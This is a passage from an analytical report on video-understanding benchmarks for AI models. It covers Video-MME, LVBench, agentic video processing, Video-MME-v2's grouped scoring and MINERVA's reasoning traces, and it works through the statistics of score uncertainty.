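Many published scores are collected on websites called trackers. AI Stats lists 87.4% on Video-MME for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and dates the score to January 27, 2026. Trackers are useful for finding scores, but their figures need checking elsewhere. The same list gives 84.8% to Gemini Embedding 2 Preview, a model that turns its input into numbers for search programs and doesn't answer questions. The site seems to have copied the figure from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dates can also be misleading, as in Wizwand's *Long-form video understanding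 and instruction following on LVBench (test)*, which dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78.4% to February 2026, although Google had published nearly the same figure in 2025.

Developers' own reports are better evidence, though each developer picks its own settings. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 89.5% for Seed 2.0 Pro, tested with subtitles. It also quotes 88.4% for Gemini 3 Pro from Google's technical report, but Google may have used different settings.

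| Date | Model | Video-MME | Input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.0% | Frames | Fu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3% | Frames and subtitles | Fu and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | Apparently at most 256 frames | Baddepudi and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 87.4% | Not stated | AI Stats |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4% | Not stated | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
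| February 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | 89.5% | Frames and subtitles | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |

On Video-MME with subtitles, the share of wrong answers fell from 18.7% to 10.5% in under two years. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors a person would avoid.

Google's latest LVBench figures come from charts in a blog post by Doshi and Lučić (2026), *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*. PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, gives the numbers in text.

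| Date | Model | LVBench | With video tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | | *Gemini 2.5* |
| February 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.4% | 80.0% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.1% | 88.6% | PPC Land |
| November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.0% | 87.5% | Long and colleagues |
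| | People | 94.4% | | Wang and colleagues |

The rise from 33.1% to 88.6% exaggerates the progress, because Google later measured Gemini 1.5 Pro at 65.7% on the same test. By Google's figures, the gain is about 23 points rather than 55, and the gap to the human score shrank from 29 points to 6.

Most of these figures are for Google's and ByteDance's models. Wizwand lists LVBench scores of 68.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 50.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most useful scores for newer models from those two companies come from Video-Index, the hard test by Song and colleagues. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.7%, about the same as the human volunteers.

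### Two small tests of hour-long video

Google also reports scores on 1H-VideoQA, its own private test, which had 125 questions as of 2024. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but people outside Google can't check the answer key or run a text-only baseline. Google's recent runs used about 397,600 tokens per question, which is about 66 minutes of footage at the roughly 100 tokens per second that Google gives for low-resolution video with sound.

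The Perception Test, a Google DeepMind benchmark with a yearly public competition, includes a task on videos of an hour or more from a collection called Walking Tours. The test set has only 59 five-option questions about seven videos. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The best entry in 2025 got 78.0%, nearly double the previous year's best, and the runner-up got 66.1%. Both entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro to caption short segments of the video and reason step by step, so their answers probably relied heavily on text.

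People score 99.6% on this task. That figure must be an average, since one mistake in 59 questions would lower a score by 1.7 points. It would fit four people each answering all 70 questions (59 for testing and 11 for validation) and making one mistake between them. The questions are evidently clear and answerable, so the 22 points between the best entry and a perfect score are real errors by the system.

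### What raised the scores

Scores first rose because context windows got longer. When LVBench came out, Gemini 1.5 Pro's public interface accepted only an hour of video. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts three hours, and Baddepudi and colleagues put the limit at about six hours for a two-million-token window at low resolution. Longer windows help on short videos too. The best models no longer have much trouble with memory questions in the main Perception Test, such as recalling an earlier event. Heyward and colleagues think this is because the models keep every frame in context and only need to look back at it.

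More frames helped too, especially on LVBench, where much of the marked evidence lasts a few seconds. But they cannot explain the whole rise. In May 2025, Google ran 1H-VideoQA with up to 7,200 frames, but on Video-MME it apparently gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 256 frames per video, or about one every ten seconds for a long video. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had received one every two seconds and scored ten points lower without subtitles. Sound may account for some of the difference, since Google does not say whether its 2025 Video-MME run included audio, but much of the improvement must have come from the model.

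One likely cause is training models to reason before they answer. Its effect is hard to isolate, because the reasoning models were also newer and had probably trained on more video. *Seed2.0 Model Card* reports one experiment on reasoning, which changes the prompt rather than the training. On TOMATO, a test of motion, ByteDance asked its models to write down the moving object's position in every frame as they reasoned, then name the kind of motion from its path. Seed 2.0 Pro rose from 59.9% to 65.3%, but the older Seed 1.8 rose only from 60.8% to 61.0%. The instruction helps only if the model can already follow the object accurately.

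The most recent gains came from tools. ByteDance's VideoCut lets a model replay a chosen part of the video at a higher frame rate. It raised Seed 1.8 from 73.0% to 78.9% on LVBench and Seed 2.0 Pro from 76.4% to 80.0%. On ZeroVideo, a harder test that includes fast motion, it raised Seed 2.0 Pro from 14.5% to 27.9%, as one would expect if the model had been missing details between frames.

### How agentic video processing works

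In Google's usual mode, which it calls static, the software takes one frame per second, and everything goes into the context window before the model starts to answer. A 90-minute lecture is 5,400 frames, whether the question concerns one slide or the whole argument. Agentic processing replaces this single pass with a loop:

1. The model receives the question and access to the video file, but not its contents.
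2. It reasons about what it needs and requests part of the video as frames, sound or transcript. It can choose the frame rate and resolution.
3. The software loads that part and adds it to the context.
4. The model either requests more or answers.

In an example from Google's documentation, the model answers a question about a lecture's three main arguments. It first searches the transcript for the topics, then loads some frames to check the slides. The transcript would help little with a question about a silent event, so the model would have to search the frames instead.

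Developers could already build such a loop, but now they only need to change one setting. Doshi and Lučić recommend the loop for finding a split-second moment, searching recordings several hours long, and counting. Google still suggests static processing for clips under five minutes when speed matters, and when every frame needs attention. The loop can delay the start of an answer because each request has to finish before the model can use the result.

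### Google's figures from September 2026

Google compared the two modes on three tests with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The third, Minerva, has complex questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Test | Static accuracy | Agentic accuracy | Static tokens per question | Agentic tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 85.1% | 88.6% | 300,300 | 36,000 |
| 1H-VideoQA | 87.5% | 88.5% | 397,600 | 47,700 |
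| Minerva | 73.7% | 79.0% | 80,900 | 33,600 |

Token use fell by 88% on the first two tests and 58% on Minerva. The 36,000 tokens for an LVBench question are enough for about 545 low-resolution frames, while an average LVBench video sampled at one frame per second has about 4,100. The number of frames used is probably lower than 545, because transcripts and reasoning also take up tokens.

Google advertises an accuracy gain of up to 7%. This is the relative gain on Minerva, where the score rose by 5.3 points. The 88% saving comes from the other two tests, so no single test shows both.

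The cost saving is smaller, at most 66% according to Doshi and Lučić. PPC Land suggests this is because the extra reasoning is billed as output. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. If a static query used 300,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and the agentic version used 30,000 and 15,000, total tokens would fall by 85%, but the cost would fall by 66%, from about 47 cents to 16.

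Google chose the tests, settings and comparison, all of which affect the results. The static runs used one low-resolution frame per second. Sharper frames might have raised their scores, and a developer already sampling fewer frames would save less than 88%. Google also does not report in its post how long each mode takes.

Google's comparison with other companies' models deserves more caution. Its chart of accuracy against cost on 1H-VideoQA puts Gemini 3.7 Flash with agentic processing at about 90% and 10 cents a question, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol at about 80% and $1.40, and Claude Opus 5 at about 65% and 50 cents. These figures are estimates read from the chart. In the main comparison, Google ran its own model at a high reasoning setting but left Claude Opus 5 at the default. On Video-Index, where academics chose the conditions, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% with tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored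 54.7%. Video-Index has different questions and tested a different Gemini model, but Google's 25-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on its own chart is weak evidence about which company is ahead.

The gain from agentic processing itself is better supported. In Long and colleagues' LVBench runs, agentic processing added 2.5 points to Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, compared with the 3.5 points Google reported for the earlier model.

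### How large does a gain have to be?

A model's score depends partly on which questions a test happens to include. If a model has accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95% of the time, a model's score falls within two standard errors of the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For 125 questions and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 125), or about 2.9 points. At the same accuracy, it is about 0.8 points for LVBench's 1,549 questions.

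When two models answer separate samples of questions, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The last column shows how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test, one-hour task | 59 | 78% | 5.4 points | 15 points |
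| 1H-VideoQA | 125 | 88% | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 88% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 89% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

The last column is too strict for Google's comparison because both modes answered the same questions, so only those that one mode got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. Suppose these make up 10% of the questions. On LVBench that is about 155 questions, and the standard error of the difference is √155 / 1,549, or 0.8 points. The 3.5-point gain is more than four times that, so it is almost certainly real. On 1H-VideoQA there would be 12 or 13 such questions, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. A one-point gain there could easily be luck, but that doesn't mean agentic processing doesn't help on that test.

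The 1H-VideoQA scores of 87.5% and 88.5% also can't come from a single run on 125 questions, because 109 right answers make 87.2%, 110 make 88.0% and 111 make 88.8%. Google must have averaged several runs or changed the number of questions since 2024. Averaging reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few questions.

These standard errors are somewhat too low, because questions about the same video are not independent. LVBench's questions come from 103 videos, and the Perception Test's 59 questions come from seven. The Perception Test winner scored 78.0% and the runner-up 66.1%, a difference of seven right answers, which may not be enough to show that the winner's method was better. Each team could also submit up to 30 times, and the best of many attempts on a small test tends to include some luck.

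### How close to the human score can a test still separate models?

The best score on LVBench is about six points below the human score of 94.4%. Two models' scores must be about two points apart to show a clear difference, so only two or three distinguishable improvements remain before a model matches people. A model could also score above 94.4%, since people make careless mistakes. But as a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of those that remain come from ambiguous questions or a wrong answer key, so a higher score is weaker evidence of understanding.

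Leading models already score too close to Video-MME's limit for the benchmark to rank them. Seed 2.0 Pro is 1.1 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, less than the 1.7 points needed to rank one above the other. On the harder successor, *Video-MME-v2*, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 5.6 points (66.1% against 60.5%, with subtitles). The order on the first test may be due to chance or different set-ups, or the two tests may measure different abilities.

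A high score on one test also does not mean that models are close to people in general. *Seed2.0 Model Card* gives human baselines for several other video tests, including these:

| Test | Kind of test | People | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOMATO | Motion | 95.2% | 65.3% |
| TVBench | Motion and order | 94.8% | 75.0% |
| TempCompass | Motion and order | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| VideoReasonBench | Reasoning | 73.8% | 77.8% |
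| EgoTempo | First-person video | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Video-MMMU | Academic subjects | 74.4% | 88.1% |

People score well above models on the first three tests, where the answer depends on what changes from frame to frame. They score low on the other three, either because the questions require specialist knowledge or because they are laborious or unclear. Beating the human baseline on one of these tests is much less impressive than scoring above 95% would be.

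The human score on Video-Index, 55.0%, may also come from a small sample. People scored 56%, 68%, 56% and 40% on its four groups of questions, all multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of only 25 questions per group. If so, the standard error of the overall score is about five points, and GPT-6 Astra's 24-point lead is still too large to be chance. Song and colleagues also compared the spread of the models' scores with the noise from the choice of questions. The ratio was 10.8 for Video-Index and 3.7 for the median benchmark they drew on, so the harder questions made the test better at distinguishing between models.

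### What an agentic score measures

With static processing, a model has to find the evidence in the frames it is given. Agentic processing also lets it select what to load, and it can use the transcript to do this. Its score then depends on search and the quality of its tools, as well as how well it interprets images.

A rough calculation shows how the two can be confused. Suppose a model sees the evidence for a share *f* of the questions and answers a share *s* of those correctly. On the rest it scores *g*, as it would without the video. Its total score is

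*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *g*.

Long and colleagues found that up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames catch the marked evidence for 82.8% of LVBench questions, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 40.5% without video. If it also scores 40.5% when the frames miss the evidence, its static score of 85.0% would mean that it is right about 94% of the time when it sees the evidence. If agentic processing raised the share of questions for which it sees the evidence from 83% to about 88%, and left its accuracy when it sees the evidence unchanged, the score would be 87.5%, which is what they measured. The whole gain could therefore come from better searching, with no improvement in understanding. The calculation ignores sound and the chance that a fact appears elsewhere in the video, so it shows only that this explanation is possible.

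Which of the two improved matters little to someone who only wants an answer about a long recording, but more to someone who wants to know whether the model can follow a film from beginning to end. A loop that loads a tenth of the footage works well when the evidence is in one place, and most of LVBench's clues are short. Counting every time a door opens would require searching nearly all the footage, which would remove much of the saving.

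Search does not guarantee a high score. The system in *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) builds a searchable record of the people, places and objects in a video, then queries it. It scored 74.1% on Video-MME's long videos. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.4% on the same videos without subtitles and 77.4% with them.

Song and colleagues found that leading models search videos in different ways. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all arranged frames in grids to view many at once. After that, GPT-6 Astra more often jumped to particular times, while the two Claude models cropped and enlarged images. Any two of the three gave the same answer to about four in five questions, but chose the same way of sampling the video for fewer than half. Claude Fable 5.1 extracted far more images than GPT-6 Astra but scored lower, so looking at more of a video did not guarantee a higher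 score.

Tools raised Claude Opus 5's score in that test by about 20 points, but some of the gain probably came from sharper and more frequent images rather than from search. Without tools, the model received at most 512 frames, one per second, shrunk to 224 pixels on the short side. With tools, it could work from video stored at two frames per second and enlarge the parts it needed.

Outsiders may find it hard to separate these effects in Google's system. They would need to compare the parts of a video the model loaded with the evidence marked in LVBench, but the example response in Google's documentation lists only an identifier and a signature for each load, with no start or end time.

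## Video-MME-v2: grouped questions and stricter scoring

By early 2026 the best scores on the first Video-MME were close to 90%, but its makers had the impression, which they did not measure, that users still ran into plenty of model failures. In April 2026 they published a successor, *Video-MME-v2*, which asks four related questions about each video and gives little credit when only one answer is right.

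### Shorter videos, harder questions

Video-MME-v2 has 800 YouTube videos and 3,200 questions. The videos average 10.4 minutes, and 99% last under 20 minutes, so the test has almost none of the long videos that Fu and colleagues collected for the first version. Gemini 3 Pro still scored lower on it, with 66.1% compared with 88.4% on the first version, so the extra difficulty doesn't come from having more footage to search.

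Very little of the 22-point drop comes from having eight options instead of four. A model that knows 84.5% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 88.4% with four options and 86.4% with eight. The two runs may have used different settings, but most of the drop probably comes from the questions themselves and from more tempting wrong options. Each question has at least one wrong option that fits part of the evidence but contradicts a single detail.

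The questions fall into three levels. Level 1 questions require a model to collect information from one or more points in the video, such as the colour of an assassin's cloak or what somebody says when a certain object appears. Level 2 questions are about change over time, such as which teams scored the first and last goals of a match. Level 3 questions need further reasoning, such as what a bird at the start of a prison film symbolizes.

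Twelve annotators spent about 2,200 hours choosing videos and writing questions, and 50 reviewers spent another 1,100 hours checking them, according to the project page for *Video-MME-v2*. That is about an hour per question, three times as long as Neptune's team measured for writing one by hand. The annotators gave Gemini 3 Pro the questions without the video and removed those it could solve. Any question changed afterwards had to pass the same check again. The paper reports no text-only score on the finished set for Gemini 3 Pro or for any model not used in the filtering. This matters because Neptune's similar filter left many questions that a later model could answer without the video.

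While writing the questions, the annotators also repeatedly tested their drafts on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised questions that were too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. This probably made the test somewhat harder for Gemini 3 Pro than for models the annotators did not use.

### Recent videos and memorised content

To keep models from answering from memory, the team chose mostly new videos. Over 80% date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% from after October 2025. The team also excluded classic films, television programmes and the best-known videos of leading creators.

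Video-MME-v2 also uses view counts as a sign of quality, which works against this rule. Its median video has 355,000 views, and popular videos are the ones people write about, copy and discuss. One group of questions covers the end of a basketball game between the Suns and the Lakers, including why a Suns player left the court (the referees had ejected him for a technical foul). A model trained after the game could have learned the reason from a news report.

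The protection also weakens over time, because a video from November 2025 is new to a model trained before then but may be in the training data of one trained a year later. The questions are public too, and a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists the right answer beside each one. Comparing a model's accuracy on the older fifth of the videos with its accuracy on the newest ones would give some idea of how much seeing videos in training raises scores, although older and newer videos may differ in other ways.

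### How four answers become one score

*Video-MME-v2* has 519 consistency groups and 281 coherence groups, based on the question counts listed in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

A consistency group tests one skill in several ways. The four questions about the basketball game, for instance, all concern causes and effects. If a model gets *N* of the four right, the group's score is (*N*/4)². Three right answers score 0.56 instead of 0.75, and one scores 0.06 instead of 0.25.

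A coherence group is meant to follow a chain of reasoning. In one example, a character in a story fakes his death. The questions ask for the signs that he died, then for details that don't fit, then for the purpose of the deception, and finally for the conclusion. Scoring counts only the correct answers before the first mistake.

The paper doesn't state how many points such a run earns. The project page says that this cut-off applies "on top of non-linear scoring", and the *Video-MME-v2* dataset notes say that non-linear scoring covers all groups. On that reading, a run of *k* right answers earns (*k*/4)², so the position of a mistake greatly affects the score.

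| Answers to questions 1 to 4 | Plain accuracy | Consistency group | Coherence group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Right, right, wrong, right | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Right, wrong, right, right | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0 |

In some coherence groups, the dataset marks two of the four questions as parallel steps. The published descriptions don't explain how a group is scored if a model gets only one of the two right.

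The rule makes most sense when each answer depends on the one before. In one group, a host hides a ball under one of several shells and swaps them twice. The questions are whether there is a ball, where it is at the end, where it was after the first swap and where it started. A model that gets the final position wrong but the starting position right has probably guessed the latter, since the team expects it to trace the ball backwards.

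The questions in the group about the prison film depend less on one another. They ask what three people have in common (they have all been in prison), what the film is about (the psychological effects of solitary confinement), who is on a bus at the beginning (prisoners) and what the bird symbolizes (hope). A model that answers that the film is about an inmate's anxiety before release also loses its credit for the bus question, even though recognizing prisoners on a bus doesn't require knowing the film's theme. In groups like this, the rule discards some answers that the model reached soundly.

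### Results

The overall score is the average over all 800 groups, multiplied by 100. The table gives results with sound or subtitles, except in the last column.

| Test-taker | Frames | Plain accuracy | Overall score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 94.9% | 90.7 | 94.8 | 91.1 | 87.9 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 66.1% | 49.4 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
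| Seed 2.0 Pro | 1 per second | 60.5% | 43.3 | 54.4 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 per second | 61.1% | 42.5 | 58.3 | 44.8 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 512 | 55.9% | 39.1 | 50.3 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 55.6% | 37.0 | 44.5 | 39.1 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 64 | 24.0% | 9.7 | 15.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was the best open model. Its two-point lead over GPT-5 depended heavily on using 512 frames. With 64 frames it scored 30.6, well behind the 37.0 that GPT-5 scored with 50. More frames don't always help, though. Qwen3.5-122B, a smaller model in the same family, scored 26.7 with 64 frames and 25.1 with 512.

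The stricter scoring hardly changes the order of the leading models. Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash swap places, but they are less than a point apart on either measure. With 800 groups, the standard error of an overall score is about one point.

Scores fall from level 1 to level 3, and the team concludes that mistakes in basic perception carry over into understanding of time and then into reasoning. The scores alone don't show this, because the levels contain different questions and level 3 may just be harder. People's scores also fell with each level. The fall also depends on sound. Working from the picture alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.2 on level 1 and 45.4 on level 2, and Seed 2.0 Pro also did slightly better on level 2. Level 1 includes four kinds of question that combine picture and sound, and hearing the video raised Gemini 3 Pro's score there by 20.8 points, compared with 4.6 on level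 2 and 10.4 on level 3. A better test of the team's explanation would be to check, in the groups that mix levels, whether a model does better on level 3 questions when it gets the earlier ones right.

The input differs between models here as well. Gemini 3 Pro received the soundtrack, while models that can't process sound received subtitles. The Gemini models also received compressed video because Google's interface limits what it accepts.

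The team also compared open models with and without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They report that thinking helps more when the model has subtitles and can cause a "significant regression" when it doesn't. The first finding holds up well. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, gained 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. The second is weaker. Of the 12 open models tested on 64 frames in both modes, thinking without subtitles raised the scores of eight, left one unchanged and lowered three. Two of the drops were only 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The third model, KimiVL-16B, fell by 3.3 points both with and without subtitles, so missing subtitles can't be the reason.

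### Later scores

Most of the models in the April results have newer successors, so a current model could probably score higher than 49.4. Small open models still score far below that. *MeSD* (2026), which introduces a training method for video models, reports results from October for several systems with about 7 billion parameters, using 64 frames and no subtitles. Its own model did best, with an overall score of 12.7 and a plain accuracy of 28.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, scored 7.9 and 21.3%.

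The Video-MME team had measured the same Qwen model at 25.3% accuracy, also with 64 frames and no subtitles. Against that figure, the accuracy improvement is 3.1 points rather than 7.1. EvalScope's main measure for the test is plain accuracy, so a model scoring 60 there would be very different from one scoring 60 on the team's leaderboard.

### Does the drop from 66.1 to 49.4 show inconsistency?

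Video-MME-v2 takes the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy and its overall score as a sign that even the best models fail to answer related questions consistently. But squaring lowers any score between 0 and 1, so the size of the gap means little unless we know how large it would be for a model whose answers are independent of each other.

Suppose a model gets each of the four questions right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of right answers, *N*, then has a mean of 4*p* and a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*). The mean of *N*² is the variance plus the square of the mean:

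4*p*(1 − *p*) + 16*p*²

Dividing by 16 gives the expected score of a consistency group:

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4

For *p* = 0.661, the formula gives 0.437 + 0.056 = 0.493, or 49.3 on the benchmark's scale. Gemini 3 Pro's reported score in consistency groups is 50.8. The formula uses only plain accuracy, and it comes close to the other test-takers' reported scores too.

| Test-taker | Plain accuracy | Consistency score if answers were independent | Reported consistency score |
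|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1% | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 60.5% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 55.9% | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

Video-MME-v2 also divides each model's overall score by its plain accuracy and uses the ratio to measure robustness. The ratio is 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. If a model's answers were independent of each other, the ratio would be (1 + 3*p*)/4, where *p* is its plain accuracy. That formula gives 75% and 43% for the two models. A weaker model automatically gets a lower ratio, so the ratio adds almost nothing to plain accuracy.

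The formula's result is uncertain because 66.1% is the average over both types of group. If Gemini 3 Pro got 67.3% of the questions right in consistency groups and 63.9% in coherence groups, the formula would give exactly 50.8. If it got 70% right in consistency groups, the formula would give 54.3, and the reported score would mean that its right answers were spread more evenly across the groups than expected by chance. The team's chart, which shows accuracy on questions 1 to 4 separately for the two types, would allow a closer check.

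If a model either had a skill completely or lacked it, it would get all four questions in a group right or all four wrong, and its consistency score would equal its plain accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are far apart, so it doesn't fit this pattern. People don't fit it either, since their few mistakes are scattered over the groups in much the same way. The questions in a group also differ on purpose, so a model could reasonably get two right and the others wrong.

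The score also doesn't detect contradictions between answers, which is what most people would mean by inconsistency. A model that mistakes one basketball player for another could give four wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and it would score lower than a model that gives two right answers and two that contradict them.

In coherence groups, Gemini 3 Pro's score is well above what independent answers would earn, at least if a run of *k* right answers earns (*k*/4)². The expected score is then

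(*p* + 3*p*² + 5*p*³ + 7*p*⁴)/16

because the chance of getting the first *k* questions right is *p* to the power *k*, and the four steps add 1, 3, 5 and 7 sixteenths. For *p* = 0.661 this gives 29.7, and the reported score is 47.0. Some of the difference arises because accuracy in these groups falls from question 1 to question 4, which makes early mistakes rarer. With accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, independent answers would earn about 33. The remaining 14 points would mean that the model follows some chains to the end and loses others near the start, which is more coherent than independent answers would be. If a run earned *k*/4 instead, the same four accuracies would give 46.6 and there would be nothing left to explain.

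Even without the stricter scoring, people got 94.9% of the questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 66.1%, so the model made nearly seven times as many mistakes. Squaring and truncation widen the gap from 28.8 points to 41.3. The way the team built the test probably favoured people a little, but that is unlikely to account for most of the original gap.

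## Harder single questions: reasoning steps, expert knowledge, sound and web search

Video-MME-v2 is hard partly because it scores four answers together. Other benchmarks score each question separately but have harder questions, often about short videos. These questions require several reasoning steps, specialist knowledge, the soundtrack as well as the picture, or facts that have to be found on the web.

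### Several steps to one answer: MINERVA

Some of the people behind Neptune later built MINERVA at Google DeepMind. People wrote all 1,515 of its questions, whereas language models drafted most of Neptune's. Each question has five options and needs at least two skills, such as counting, reading on-screen text or working out someone's goal. The 223 videos average 12 minutes and include short films, sport, board games, science lessons and cooking. The team left out mainstream films, which models may know from training.

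One question asks how many times the ball changes hands during the play that takes a basketball team called Pampanga to 52 points. A viewer has to find when the scoreboard reaches 52, go back to the start of the play at 07:07, and follow the ball until the basket at 07:16. The answer is three, and a mistake at any step can lead to a different number.

The annotators also wrote out the steps that lead to each answer. These reasoning traces average 92 words and include about four timestamps from the video.

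The MINERVA team gave its questions to four language models without the video and discarded those that the models agreed on and got right, to remove questions that could be guessed. On the finished test, four models scored between 18.9% and 23.0% from the text alone, where chance is 20%. The highest score came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only one of the four that had not been used in the filtering. Adding a transcript of the speech raised the best of these scores only to 29.2%, so MINERVA depends on the picture much more than Neptune does.

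At release in May 2025, people scored 92.5% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.2%. GPT-4.1 got 54.0%, and the best open model got 35.9%. Counting was the hardest skill for the models. The prompt also affected scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46.5% when it had to answer directly, 51.2% when told to reason step by step, and 53.5% when the prompt also listed what good reasoning about a video requires.

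Gemini 3.7 Flash has since reached 79.0% in Google's own September 2026 test. *VLX-VR* (2026), which presents a video reasoning system, uses MINERVA as its main test because the traces let researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Sorting errors with the traces

A model can choose the right option for a bad reason. For one MINERVA question, a model had to identify the colours in which the aliens in a video speak. Its response was that the video was entirely about Scrabble and had no aliens, so the question rested on a false premise. It chose option E on that basis, and E was the correct answer, "green and red". In another case, a model had to count the cars that pass while a man speaks for the first time. It placed his speech at 7:15 instead of 0:05 but still gave the correct number, 11.

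*MINERVA* doesn't report how common this is, but guessing alone could account for a fair amount of it. By the usual formula for five options, a model that scores 66.2% knows about 58% of the answers and guesses another 8% correctly, so about one in eight of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, the team took 400 written explanations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, two for each of 200 questions. Human raters compared them with the annotators' traces and graded four aspects of each on a three-point scale. The team converted these grades to scores from 0 to 1, then had Gemini 2.0 Pro grade the explanations, once with the annotators' traces and once without.

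| What the explanation had to get right | Human raters | Gemini 2.0 Pro with the traces | Gemini 2.0 Pro without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of the video to look at | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| What can be seen, heard or read there | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| The logic | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| All the necessary steps | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The explanations were worst at timing, then at perception. The team concludes that models fail mostly at the video part of the task and that their logic is comparatively sound. The last column shows why the traces are needed. Without them, the automatic judge accepted many explanations that pointed to the wrong part of the video. With them, its timing grades followed the human ones fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its logic grades correlated only weakly with the human ones, at about 0.2, with or without the traces.

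The ranking of errors is probably right, but the four grades aren't independent. A model that looks at the wrong minute will also describe the wrong things, so some of the perception errors are timing errors. The high grade for logic is also hard to interpret, because a model can add up the wrong numbers correctly without showing that it could handle a harder argument with the right ones. And a model's written explanation may not be how it reached its answer.

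VideoReasonBench also requires several reasoning steps. Its videos show a series of operations on something that is hidden part of the time, so a viewer has to work out its state. The best model listed in ByteDance's Seed 2.0 model card already scores slightly higher than people.

### Expert knowledge: Video-MMMU and MMVU

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Video-MMMU*, treat a video as a lesson. They collected 300 college-level lectures and worked solutions in six disciplines, from art to engineering, averaging just over eight minutes. Each video has three questions:

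- Perception questions ask for something the video shows or says, such as the values in a handwritten calculation.
- Comprehension questions check whether the viewer understood it. If the video works out how long an object thrown at 25 degrees stays in the air, the question changes the angle to 30.
- Adaptation questions need the same method for a new problem. After a video that breaks one repeating signal into simple waves (a Fourier series), the question shows a signal with a different shape.

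At release, senior undergraduates scored 74.4% overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.8% and GPT-4o 61.2%, where chance is 14%. The students scored 84.3% on perception and 60.3% on adaptation, while Claude scored 72.0% and 55.7%.

A high score on such questions could come from the lecture or from knowledge the model already had. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues had students and models answer the adaptation questions before and after watching. They report a "knowledge gain" of 33.1% for the students, 15.6% for GPT-4o and 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

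The gain can't be a plain difference between two scores. There are 300 adaptation questions, so scores move in steps of a third of a point, and no two of them differ by 33.1. The figure does fit a formula that measures how much of the missing score the video supplied:

(after − before) / (100% − before)

If the students got 122 questions right before watching and 181 after, they gained 59 of the 178 they had missed, or 33.1%. The same formula gives approximate starting scores for the two models.

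| Test-taker | Before watching (calculated) | After watching | Knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41% | 60.3% | 33.1% |
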